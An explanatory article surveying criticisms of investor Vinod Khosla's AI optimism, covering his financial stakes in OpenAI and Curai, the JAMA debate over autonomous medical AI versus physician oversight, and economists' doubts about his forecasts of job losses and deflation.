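# Criticisms of Vinod Khosla's AI techno-optimism and his replies

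## Khosla's claims about AI and his financial interests

Vinod Khosla is an Indian-born Silicon Valley investor who argues that artificial intelligence will make expert knowledge almost free, eliminate most jobs and, if governments share out the gains, leave everyone better off. He calls himself a techno-optimist, a term for someone who believes that faster technological progress is the main route to human welfare and should not be slowed. Doctors, economists, advocates of freely downloadable AI models and AI safety researchers dispute different parts of his case. Another complaint, which can apply to any part of it, is that he makes money if people believe him.

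Khosla co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems. By his own account, he was then on the team that invested in Netscape, the first important web browser, and helped start Juniper, which built equipment for the internet's backbone. Early investments in Amazon and Google followed. His firm, Khosla Ventures, is about twenty years old and was the first outside investor in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It was in talks to raise up to $5.5 billion for new funds, its largest sum ever, according to *Khosla Ventures is raising up to $5.5bn, its biggest ever* (Dina, 2026).

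### The argument of the 2024 essay

Khosla set out his views at greatest length in *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* (2024), an essay of some 13,000 words that he published on his firm's website in September of that year. He answers the common fears about AI one at a time, describes the future he hopes for, and then turns to the economics of getting there. Without the digressions, the argument runs like this:

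1. AI multiplies the human mind as engines multiplied human muscle.
2. Expertise, and later physical labor, therefore becomes nearly free.
3. Most jobs disappear, if a job means work that people must do to support themselves.
4. Markets alone would leave the gains in few hands, so governments must redistribute them.
5. Slowing down would hand the lead to China, which is a worse danger than AI escaping human control.

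Khosla compares AI to engines. People once had levers, pulleys and animals to help them, and the energy for human work came from food. Engines ran on coal and oil instead, so output no longer depended on how much a person could eat and lift. Khosla expects AI to do the same for thinking. He regards the microprocessor, the internet and the smartphone as tools for the brain to use, and puts AI in a different class.

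Khosla expects AI first to multiply what workers can do, which often makes them more valuable, and later to replace them, which makes them less valuable. For about a decade, he predicts, a typical knowledge worker will oversee four or five AI "interns" and get perhaps two to five times as much done. After that, the AI will increasingly work without a supervisor.

Khosla thinks the knowledge of oncologists, structural engineers and tutors will become nearly free, much as microprocessors made computing power so cheap that a phone now holds what once filled a room. He expects robots to follow five to ten years behind the software, with perhaps a billion two-legged ones at work in 25 years.

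In his main moral appeal, Khosla cites a finding in the medical journal *The Lancet* that better primary care could prevent 63 percent of child deaths in the 42 countries where most of them occur, about six million a year. He asks why anyone should worry more about a remote chance of murderous AI than about the certainty of these deaths. The finding was already twenty years old when he wrote, but he presents it as the current toll. His appeal also depends on medical expertise being the main thing these children lack. A free AI doctor helps much less where they lack drugs, vaccines or a clinic within walking distance.

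Khosla estimates that within 25 years AI could do 80 percent of the work in 80 percent of occupations. The usual reply is that new jobs appeared when earlier machines destroyed old ones. He accepts that this may happen again for a while but doubts that it can last, because retraining only helps if people can still do something better than machines. He also distinguishes what AI can do from what a society will let it do, and expects each country to decide the latter for itself.

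Khosla writes that the market, left alone, will probably produce both abundance and wider inequality, because labor loses value relative to capital. He therefore favors some form of redistribution, perhaps a universal basic income, which the state would pay regularly to everyone, working or not. He also expects deflation, a sustained fall in the general price level, and welcomes it because such a payment would then buy more. On whether a country could afford this, he calculates that growth of 5 percent a year for fifty years would bring output per head to about $1 million. The compounding is right, since that growth would multiply output more than elevenfold. But output per head is an average, so it would be the same even if a few thousand people owned nearly all of the output.

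Khosla accepts that misalignment, meaning an AI system pursuing goals that its developers or users did not intend, is a real risk, though he usually writes of "sentient AI". He ranks it alongside asteroids and pandemics, and well below the risk of losing the technological race to an authoritarian government such as China's. He therefore wants far more money for safety research and, in time, compulsory off switches, but no regulation that would slow developers down. He makes one large exception to his dislike of early regulation. In an interview with Joaquin (2024), in *If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen*, he said that he had been lobbying to ban the open release of state-of-the-art systems. That is, he wants no frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) to be an open model, one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Khosla and his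 critics often call such models "open source".

A reader can accept some of the five claims without accepting the others. For example, someone could agree that expertise is getting cheap but doubt that jobs will vanish. Someone who accepts both claims could still conclude that AI should arrive more slowly, so that governments have time to arrange the redistribution. Only the claim about China rules out slowing down, and much of the essay's case against delay depends on it.

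### Abundance and the politics it depends on

Khosla writes in the essay that AI "is necessary, but it is not sufficient" for utopia, and he calls the good outcome a "very achievable probability" if society makes the right choices. In his summary of the essay, he describes the future as a series of "policy choices, not technological inevitability". In a set of slides with the same title (2025), he shortened this to "AI makes post-scarcity possible; policy makes it fair".

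He repeated the condition in July 2026. Elon Musk had told *The Economist* that by 2036 AI and robots would produce so many goods and services that money would no longer matter. Khosla replied on X that this would hold "only if the politics permits this great abundance", and linked to the 2024 essay. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, took the reply as a warning that producing abundance and distributing it are separate problems, and that solving one does not guarantee solving the other. On that reading, critics who argue only that markets will not share the gains do not disagree with Khosla.

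But "permits" is an odd word for redistribution, and Khosla's political worries in the essay are both that governments will fail to spread the wealth and that people will get in the way. He lists the Screen Actors Guild, politicians who exploit public fear, and present-day Luddites among the obstacles. These worries conflict, because a union that holds up AI in its members' workplaces is an obstacle to abundance but also one of the few bodies strong enough to make owners share the proceeds.

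Khosla's reasons for expecting a good political outcome are fairly thin. He says that capitalism exists by permission of voters and that a much richer society will be more willing to give. One of his own examples counts against this. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, American manufacturing jobs moved overseas, and Khosla himself observes that little policy went toward retraining or supporting the people who lost them. This happened even though those people could vote and the country as a whole kept getting richer.

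The condition also makes the overall forecast hard to disprove, since Khosla could blame politics for any shortfall. His narrower claims, about how well AI diagnoses patients or about employment and prices, are easier to test.

### The money at stake

In 2019 Khosla Ventures invested $50 million in OpenAI, then a nonprofit with no clear way of earning money. Fortune (2026) reports that the investment valued OpenAI at $1 billion and that Khosla's first check was twice as large as any earlier one he had written in 40 years. He sent his firm's investors a letter apologizing for it. Fortune (2023), citing a profile in The Information, put the resulting stake at 5 percent. Later funding rounds have probably diluted that share, but at the $1.25 trillion valuation reported by Deutscher (2026), even 1 percent of the company would be worth $12.5 billion, or 250 times the original investment. Part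 of any such gain would go to the firm's investors.

Khosla has also invested in Curai Health, which his son Neal co-founded in 2017. Time's profile *Neal Khosla* describes an AI-assisted subscription service that lets patients text health care professionals at any hour for $15 a month if their employer does not pay. Khosla also has a financial interest in fusion, which he bets on in the essay to supply the utopia's electricity. Khosla Ventures' homepage lists Commonwealth Fusion Systems among the firm's early investments.

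The objection became prominent in August 2026, when the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article by Khosla, the health policy scholar Ezekiel Emanuel, Emanuel's research assistant Abe Baker-Butler and Khosla's son. They argue for autonomous medical AI, which questions patients, diagnoses and recommends treatment without a doctor approving each decision. They oppose keeping a human in the loop, which means requiring a person to review or approve the system's decisions.

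The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, from an Australian news site for doctors, is the angriest response on this point. It complains that Curai would benefit from exactly the regulatory change the JAMA article recommends, and that JAMA printed the authors' affiliations without warning readers how these might influence the argument. It also quotes Kent Anderson, who writes about scientific publishing and called the JAMA article "basically an ad in editorial clothing", and reports that the technology site The Decoder had also pointed to what two of the authors stood to gain. Outside medicine, Lichtenberg made the same complaint in passing about both Khosla and Musk when writing about their predictions of abundance.

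Khosla has disclosed his interests publicly. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Khosla attacked the board in an opinion piece, which he began by stating that he was OpenAI's first venture investor. In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, an article calling for experiments with AI in control of care, he and his co-author disclosed his investment in Curai, his son Neal's company. They added that doctors there supervise the AI, which suggests that the company does not depend on the change they were recommending. But Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel: 'We're going to have autonomous clinical AI'*, cites a post on X in which Neal Khosla wrote that the point of founding Curai was to show that AI could do "the core cognitive work of medicine" better than people can.

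The 2024 essay discloses less than either article. Khosla opens it with a list of his past investments and later cites OpenAI's work on training models with human feedback as a sign that researchers are making progress on the control problem. He does not mention in the essay that his firm owns part of OpenAI, though a visitor to the firm's homepage could find that out immediately.

Vinay Prasad, an oncologist, agrees with critics of the JAMA article that its authors profit from AI companies, but he replies that the vast majority of people who write essays in JAMA also profit from what they recommend. He says doctors who praise a drug often consult for its maker, and those who praise a device are often paid to implant it. Prasad has long criticized this, and he would welcome a rebuttal to every conflicted article by an author without conflicts, as long as the journal applied the rule to everyone.

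"Vast majority" is probably too strong. The Medical Republic cites an audit of the drug and device editorials that JAMA published in 2016. Among those with a US-based physician author, nearly 22 percent had an author with a financial tie to the product under discussion. The audit covers only one year and one kind of article, but it suggests that such conflicts are common, though not universal. Other authors' conflicts are a reason to read those authors warily too, and they don't make Khosla's harmless.

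A financial interest is a reason to expect flattering examples, optimistic dates and some silence about downsides from the person making an argument. It cannot make a premise false, and treating it as a refutation is a fallacy called the circumstantial ad hominem. Khosla can hardly object to readers taking his interests into account, because he does the same with physicians. He writes in the essay that they tend to operate more when they are paid for surgery, so it is hard to call them unbiased. By the same reasoning, doctors who insist that a doctor must always have the last word also have an interest in that claim.

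Khosla's firm stood to lose the $50 million it invested in OpenAI in 2019 if he had misjudged the technology, which was, if anything, a reason to take his judgment seriously. Once the firm held the stake, it could also gain from other people's enthusiasm and from light regulation, whether or not his forecasts for the 2040s come true. Khosla told Joaquin that he had written about abundance and income disparity in 2014, five years before the OpenAI deal. That is decent evidence that his worry about jobs is sincere, though he could still be wrong. Of the policies he recommends, redistribution would presumably cost the owners of AI companies a great deal, while a ban on open frontier models would spare OpenAI some competition from free models.

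Khosla's financial interest in AI matters more when readers can't check his claims. If he and his co-authors cite a trial in which AI diagnosed patients better than doctors did, their shareholdings hardly matter, because readers can check who the patients were and how the researchers scored the answers. But nobody can look up whether losing to China is worse than losing control of AI, or how many jobs will be left in 2049. On those questions readers have to rely on Khosla's judgment, and it is reasonable to rely on it less because his firm owns part of OpenAI.

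## Doctors' objections to replacing physicians with AI

At a health technology conference in 2012, Khosla compared medicine to witchcraft, arguing that much of it rests on tradition, and said that machines would replace 80 percent of doctors. He later said they would replace 80 percent of what doctors do. That is a much weaker claim about doctors' jobs, because a doctor with four fifths less work per patient could see five times as many patients. Khosla has since said something similar. *Will AI Replace Doctors?* (Battelle, 2025) reports his prediction at a 2024 gathering that AI would make care essentially free and let doctors extend their knowledge and caregiving five- to tenfold.

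The cardiologist Eric Topol is also enthusiastic about AI, but he wants doctors to stay in charge. In *Deep Medicine* (2019), he hoped that machines would take over routine work and give doctors more time with their patients. In an August 2026 JAMA article, Vinod Khosla, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler and Neal Khosla argue that, for much of medicine, keeping doctors in charge may soon make care worse.

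### The case against a doctor in the loop

The four authors write that AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five mental tasks: getting the relevant facts from a patient, drawing up a differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms), choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. They expect the gap to widen because AI is improving while doctors who rely on it get less practice.

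Their forecast is more modest than the angry replies suggest. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) quotes their prediction that superior autonomous AI will likely be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". They exclude surgery, childbirth and colonoscopy, which today's robots cannot handle on their own. According to a synopsis by epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, they say their conclusion is "unsettling but seems probable".

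Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists much of their evidence. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9 percent of a subset of 302. In a 2023 trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients under standard care. The article also cites a few recent studies in which doctors matched or beat AI, for instance at diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder.

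Many doctors could accept all of this and conclude that they should use AI. The more provocative claim is that once AI alone is reliably better than a doctor alone, a doctor who checks its work makes the results worse. For example, if an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a doctor reviewing its answers corrects five of the ten errors but overturns eight correct answers, together they get 87 right. Supervision helps only if the doctor can tell the AI's mistakes from its correct answers, and that gets harder as the mistakes get rarer.

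A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical, found that pairing people with AI improved results where the people were better than the AI, but adding a person made results significantly worse where the AI was better. Google's *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* reports that AI helped clinicians diagnose 302 difficult published cases, but that they still did worse than the AI alone. The correct diagnosis was among the first ten guesses in 59.1 percent of cases for the AI alone, 51.7 percent for clinicians with the AI, and 44.4 percent for clinicians with search engines.

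One explanation the paper gives is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three quarters of studies on the subject find it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. The paper also cites chess, where AI alone had surpassed even the best teams of people and computers by 2017. The comparison makes AI look a little better than it should, because everyone at a chessboard can see all the pieces, whereas a doctor and an AI may know different things about a patient.

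The evidence is also somewhat weaker than the word "worsen" implies. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which the authors cite in support, found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. In those studies, the doctors appeared to add nothing, rather than to do harm. Prasad, the oncologist who defended the authors over their conflicts of interest, thinks it "absolutely possible" that doctors will override AI and make outcomes worse, and is surprised that anyone would disagree about what AI might do.

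### Curated cases and real patients

Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, was the JAMA article's main target. In the book *A Giant Leap*, he had argued that AI-aided physicians would provide the best care and that AI alone would be medicine's "economy class". Wachter answered the article in an essay and later published Emanuel and Baker-Butler's reply to that essay. Both Khoslas took part in the emails that led up to the reply but did not sign it.

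The two sides agree on a lot. In a passage quoted in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Wachter accepts that AI will often beat humans "given a curated set of facts", and that doctors who intervene may sometimes get in the way. But patients don't arrive with curated facts, and they usually don't know which details matter, so someone has to ask.

Wachter's evidence is an experiment from Oxford. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to respond as if they had the symptoms. Some participants consulted one of three large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or health websites. The models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time when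 the researchers gave them the full text of a scenario. People consulting the models named one less than 34.5 percent of the time, which was worse than the control group.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler call this "just a bad study". They object that the participants were describing somebody else's illness to a chatbot rather than their own. One participant, whose scenario involved the worst headache of the patient's life, typed only that it was a bad headache. They argue that someone who actually had that headache would have told the chatbot it was the worst of their life.

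This is a fair criticism, but it explains less than half of the failure. In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66 to 73 percent of conversations. The drop from 95 percent to about 70 happened because the models got incomplete information or misread it, and real patients might well do better there. The larger drop, from about 70 percent to 34, happened because participants saw the right condition, often among wrong suggestions, and didn't put it in their answers. It isn't obvious that being ill would make people better at picking it out.

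A better defense of autonomous AI would be that it doesn't leave the choice to the patient. The models' age also matters, because Bean and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ in the autumn of 2024, and all three are now far behind the best. They expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether those models would also do better in conversations with real users.

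To show that AI can question patients, the reply cites a study of AMIE, a Google system built for medical conversations. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Google researchers, compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors. AMIE and the doctors interviewed actors by text chat, using 159 case scenarios. Specialists rated AMIE favorably for eliciting the patient's complaints 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the doctors.

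The patients in this study were actors, so like the Oxford participants they were describing somebody else's illness. If that disqualifies the Oxford study, it should at least weaken this one, although trained actors are presumably more careful than members of the public paid £2.25. The doctors also had to work by text chat, which they were not used to.

A more serious problem is that Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite the study to show that AI is better than doctors at obtaining information, which the study gives little reason to think. To find out why AMIE's diagnoses were better, the Google team had it diagnose from transcripts of the doctors' interviews. It did about as well as it had from its own interviews, so the team concluded that AMIE was roughly equal to the doctors at obtaining information and better at interpreting it. That finding is still impressive, and it supports the JAMA article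 on diagnosis.

The JAMA article also cites a test on 56 difficult cases in which a Microsoft system made the correct diagnosis about four times as often as doctors did, and at lower cost. But the doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, as they normally would.

Actors and written cases also leave out some of what real patients do, unless someone builds it in. A real patient may forget a drug, hide a drinking habit or answer a different question from the one the AI asked. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), which tabulates comparisons of AI with physicians, warns that most rely on simulated cases and do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care.

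### The 461 urgent care visits

The other study in the reply did involve real patients. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, looked back at 461 video visits to an urgent care service run by the Los Angeles hospital Cedars-Sinai and the company K Health. Before each visit, K Health's software asked the patient about 25 questions in five minutes, read the patient's medical record and suggested a diagnosis and treatment. Then a doctor saw the patient by video and decided what to do. Experienced physicians later graded both sets of decisions:

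| Grade | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

Emanuel and Baker-Butler stress that the doctors did worse "even though physicians had access to the AI's recommendations". They see this as AI outperforming doctors who supervise it, outside the laboratory. However, the doctors had to scroll down to see the recommendations, and nobody knows how many did. In Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025), the study's co-author Caroline Goldzweig calls this its "major uncertainty". If most of the doctors never scrolled, the study compares AI with unaided doctors and provides no evidence about doctors supervising AI.

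K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped grade the cases. The graders knew which recommendations came from the AI. In 114 of the 199 cases where the AI and the doctor differed, the first two graders disagreed so much that a third had to step in. In *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, a physician's critique, Shahriar adds that the researchers picked the simplest complaints in the simplest setting.

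The AI's lead also varied by complaint. For respiratory complaints, about two thirds of the visits, graders preferred the AI in 15.9 percent of cases and the doctor in 11.7 percent. For urinary complaints, a fifth of the visits, the figures were 40.8 and 9.2 percent, and these visits accounted for nearly two thirds of the AI's net advantage. Another co-author, Joshua Pevnick, said the doctors were better at getting a complete history from patients, which counts against the reply on the point in dispute.

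In 133 further visits, the software could not determine whether the patient needed an emergency department, so it suggested considering one and withheld all its other advice. Shahriar counts this as a limitation, and it is one when comparing AI with doctors, because the AI skipped cases that were hard for it. But it seems a fairly sensible way to run a clinic. In the example of the 100 cases, an AI that could pick out the 15 it was most likely to get wrong could send only those to the doctor, who would then have no chance to make the other 85 worse. The argument against a human in the loop is only an argument against having doctors review every case.

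### Better decisions and better health

The urgent care researchers had no follow-up data, so they couldn't tell whether patients with the higher-graded treatment recovered faster. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, thinks the whole case for autonomous AI has this gap. For decades, hospitals have identified steps that seem linked to good results, measured how often doctors take them, and pushed doctors to take them more often. Some of those steps turned out to help patients, but others spread widely on weak evidence. Studies of AI also mostly grade steps, such as taking a history, choosing a test and following a guideline.

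Ranji's example is a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI advised clinicians. The clinicians' records of diagnoses and treatment plans improved, but the rate of treatment failure, the trial's main outcome, did not improve.

The trial is a good reason not to infer patients' health from paperwork, but it doesn't settle the argument with Khosla and his co-authors, who say that having clinicians work with AI wastes much of what AI can do. The trial tested that arrangement, so they could cite its disappointing result as support. But the result isn't evidence that AI would have done better without clinicians.

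The JAMA article acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated examinations, and adds that current rules on liability, regulation and payment limit how far anyone can test AI alone on real patients. Both points are true, but regulators will want evidence from real patients before they relax the rules, and more simulations won't provide it. Google has extended its research to repeated appointments. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compares AMIE with 21 doctors over 100 such scenarios, but it also uses actors, so it can't measure whether patients' health improves.

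### The doorman

Wachter also suspects that anyone who defines doctors by diagnosis and treatment is overlooking other parts of the job, and that patients will go on valuing those parts even as AI gets better. He compares this to a hotel that decides a doorman's job is to open the door and replaces him with an automatic one, then discovers that he also greeted guests, hailed taxis and kept troublemakers out.

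Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman "doesn't cause deaths". They write that doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year, and that between 15 and 35 percent of older people living outside institutions take drugs that are inappropriate for them under guidelines. They compare supervised AI to human-driven cars with automatic safety features, which by their figures still kill 70 percent more people than Waymo's driverless cars would.

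They are right that the doctor's other contributions have to be worth more than any accuracy lost by keeping the doctor. But estimating that loss requires comparing the 12 million errors with the number an autonomous AI would make with the same patients, and nobody has evidence on that comparable to Waymo's years on public roads. The reply also says little about what those other contributions are.

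Prasad answers the objection more directly by asking how much of the human part of the job needs a doctor. He guesses that an oncologist spends perhaps 5 percent of the week talking about the end of life, and that a palliative care doctor or an oncology nurse could do much of that. He imagines the JAMA authors preferring an AI plus a nurse with an excellent bedside manner, who visits at home, to an oncologist in a cold clinic. His argument accepts that patients need people but denies that they need physicians in their present role. It is weaker for the parts of the job that nobody has thought to list, which were the point of the hotel story. A clinic can find those parts only by trying to do without them, preferably on a small scale and with the doctors still available.

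### Who answers for mistakes

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organization in the United States, calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that its role is to assist. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens that physicians "have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. This is a weak argument, because people might well come to want that if the AI were better than doctors at recognizing heart attacks.

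Two physicians, Parsons at the University of Virginia and Rodman at Harvard, make a more careful case in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. But they say doctors must remain responsible for treatment decisions, however accurate AI becomes, because someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and answer for the result.

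This objection would stand even if Khosla and his co-authors were right about all the studies. But a company can be answerable for a treatment without a doctor approving it, much as an airline is answerable for its autopilot. And a doctor who signs off on advice they cannot reliably correct is mostly just formally accountable. The point about circumstances is harder to answer, because even with a correct diagnosis, whether a frail patient should accept a risky treatment depends on what that patient cares about.

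Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that AI will inevitably make mistakes, that nobody should think it "foolproof", and that questions of liability and payment need answers before AI can spread widely.

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale of the software company Palantir, has drafted a model law that offers one answer. As Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes it, a state would license a company to diagnose and prescribe through AI with no human supervising each case. The company would have a provider's relationship with its patients, as a doctor does, and would have to perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider", so it would be answerable for mistakes. The entry requirements are loose, though. If the state fails to decide within 90 days, the company gets a two-year provisional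 license based on its own sworn statement. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed.

In Utah, an AI from the company Doctronic already renews some prescriptions. Owens wrote in August 2026 that autonomous care was poised to grow quickly there without any "real regulatory backbone", and that it was still largely unsettled who is liable for an AI's errors and how to pay for its care. Renewing a drug that a patient already takes is a low-risk place to start, so good results there would be weak evidence of how an AI would handle Whyte's patient with chest pain.

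## Economists' doubts about job losses and falling prices

Khosla predicts that AI will outperform many kinds of workers, including doctors, salespeople, farm workers, structural engineers and chip designers. In 2024 he forecast on the Khosla Ventures website that AI could do 80 percent of the work in 80 percent of jobs within 25 years, which is 64 percent of all work if jobs are equal in size.

He has since brought the date forward by nearly two decades. In July 2025 he predicted that AI would be able to do 80 percent of any economically valuable job within five years, according to Lutz (2025), in *Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla predicts AI will replace 80% of jobs*. In the March 2026 interview in Fortune's *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026), he said "80% of all jobs, so two-thirds of all jobs", starting in about 2030. The two-thirds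 is presumably his earlier figure of 64 percent, rounded up. He added that labor makes up $15 trillion of American GDP, roughly half, and that this "will mostly go away".

The 80 percent forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, while the $15 trillion figure is a much stronger claim about what employers will stop paying for. Khosla drew this distinction himself in the 2024 essay and added that adoption might lag well behind the technology. In the March interview, he thought it unlikely that German companies, which have workers' representatives on their boards, would let AI replace jobs, but he expected Chinese companies to do so. Headlines tend to omit the distinction. In Lutz's headline, AI replaces the jobs, and Royle (2024) also changed "can" to "will" in *Silicon Valley billionaire Vinod Khosla says AI will handle 80% of work*.

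There is already a wide gap between what AI can do and how much people use it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and called adoption "widespread but shallow". People use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half of workers use it. Users and non-users often do very similar work, so the technology's limits can't fully explain why many workers don't use it.

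Academic economists who doubt such forecasts mostly dispute the general view, not Khosla himself. Bunn and Muresianu (2026), analysts at the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, do name him. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, they doubt that AI justifies rewriting the tax code, as he and others propose. They point out that workers and owners have kept roughly stable shares of national income through a century of labor-saving inventions. They add that Americans started about 63 million jobs in 2025 and left about as many, and that people could take some of the gains from AI as leisure, perhaps in a four-day week.

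The stable shares are reasonably good evidence, but Khosla's central claim is that this pattern will end, because earlier machines left people with something they could still do better and he expects that AI will not. The hiring figures show that workers can change jobs quickly when other jobs are available.

### Acemoglu's small number

The best-known case for modest effects comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate. In 2024 he estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. Stripped down, his formula is:

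productivity gain ≈ share of output that AI affects × average cost saving

Acemoglu put the share at a little under 5 percent and the saving at about 15 percent. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years, too small for most people to notice.

Using Khosla's numbers, if labor is half of output and AI does 64 percent of that labor, AI affects 32 percent of output. In an example about doctors, Khosla supposes that AI cuts the cost of expertise by 90 percent. The gain would then be 0.32 × 0.9, or about 29 percent, some forty times Acemoglu's figure. The two men could therefore agree on the formula and still get very different results, because they disagree about how much work AI can do and how cheaply.

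MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's paper with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula in the same year and reached a very different conclusion. Acemoglu's estimate covers only ten years and relies on studies of AI from 2023 and earlier, so it is weak evidence about the systems of 2026, let alone 2049. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework but covers a wider range of occupations and adds an adoption timeline based on how the web and cloud computing spread.

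A gain of 29 percent over 25 years, however, adds only about one percentage point a year to growth. Khosla hopes growth will rise from 2 percent to 5 percent, so his own inputs yield about a third of the increase he wants.

He could fairly reply that the formula doesn't work for changes this large. It uses today's pattern of spending, which causes little error if AI makes a few tasks slightly cheaper. But if a third of the economy's costs fall by nine tenths, that pattern will change, and the effect on output depends on how. If firms and consumers switch toward whatever has become cheap, enough to keep spending the same share of their money on it, output roughly doubles. If instead every product still needs the other 68 percent of inputs in the same amounts, costs would fall only to 68 percent of what they were, even if AI did its part for nothing. The economy could then produce about 47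 percent more, and improving the AI further would add nothing.

Economists call the inputs that limit total output "weak links". Even if architects were free, a builder would still need land, permits and concrete. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, argue that weak links limit the explosive growth that some people expect from AI. Their argument is about that general expectation, but it applies to Khosla with some force, because he leaves a fifth of the work in most jobs to people. It weakens if robots and better AI remove the remaining links one by one, as he expects.

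Acemoglu's formula also leaves out faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticizes it mainly for this omission, and suggests that even a modest shift toward research that relies on computing power could double the growth rate of productivity. Faster research is probably Khosla's best route to 5 percent, since each discovery can raise output in ways that a count of existing tasks would not include.

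### Ten times as many visits to the doctor

When work gets cheaper, people may buy more of it, so the amount of work need not fall. In the essay, Khosla uses the example of American doctors, whose pay he puts at about $350 billion a year. If AI cuts the cost of medical expertise by 90 percent, people would have to use ten times as much of it for total spending to stay the same. He says it is hard to know whether they would. Cheaper orthopedic care won't lead to more broken legs, but people might want far more preventive care and therapy.

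Economists summarize such guesses with the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If it stays constant at 0.5, a tenfold fall in price multiplies use by the square root of ten. The result is very sensitive to the number chosen:

| Price elasticity | Use multiplies by | Annual spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | $55 billion |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | $111 billion |
| 1.0 | 10 | $350 billion |
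| 1.5 | 32 | $1.1 trillion |

The number may be low in medicine because insured patients already pay much less than the full cost of a visit. A cut in that cost might not change their behavior much, although shorter waits could. Khosla makes a similar point about accounting, saying that a company won't order ten audits just because they have become cheap.

The $111 billion figure leaves out another $239 billion that patients, employers and insurers could spend on other things, which somebody would have to produce. This is the usual reply to fears of mass unemployment. Fortune (2026) reports a version by George, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who accuses alarmists of the "lump-of-labor" fallacy, the belief that an economy has only a fixed amount of work to do. Andreessen Horowitz, like Khosla, invests heavily in AI, so investors with a stake in the technology evidently don't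 all make the same forecast.

George's favorite example is John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that people would eventually work 15 hours a week. People found new things to want instead. Khosla also cites it in his essay, but as an inspiration.

Khosla accepts that new kinds of jobs may appear for a while, so he is not really committing the fallacy. He worries that AI will do the new work as well. He also worries about the speed of the change. Farming's share of American employment fell from more than 40 percent in 1900 to 4 percent in 1970, but that took three generations. The new-demand argument shows that there will be more work to do, but not that employers will want people to do it.

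That further argument is comparative advantage. Even if AI were better at everything, it would make economic sense to use scarce chips and electricity where they add the most value and leave the remaining work to people. The argument is sound, but it guarantees only that people can find something useful to do, not that the work will pay enough to live on, particularly if computing power keeps getting cheaper.

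Khosla has lately moved a little toward his critics by arguing that new demand will create work. In *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates*, a June 2026 *Financial Times* article reprinted by the website Kritik Bakis, he expects AI to help 50 million Americans, a large fraction of today's workforce, find new work by 2035 as "micro-entrepreneurs". They would pursue a craft while AI handled the accounts and marketing, and buyers would pay for the human touch.

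### Would prices fall?

Khosla expects AI to cause deflation. Lichtenberg reports that at a Stanford event, Khosla predicted five years of rising productivity and cost cutting, followed by a "deflationary decade". But cheaper goods don't automatically lower overall prices. Televisions have been getting cheaper for decades, while overall prices have risen almost every year.

When some prices fall, people have more to spend on other things. A central bank that wants prices to rise by 2 percent a year can also cut interest rates or create money until they do. An economy could therefore become far richer without deflation. Legal advice and household robots would cost very little, while land and anything else AI can't make more of would cost more.

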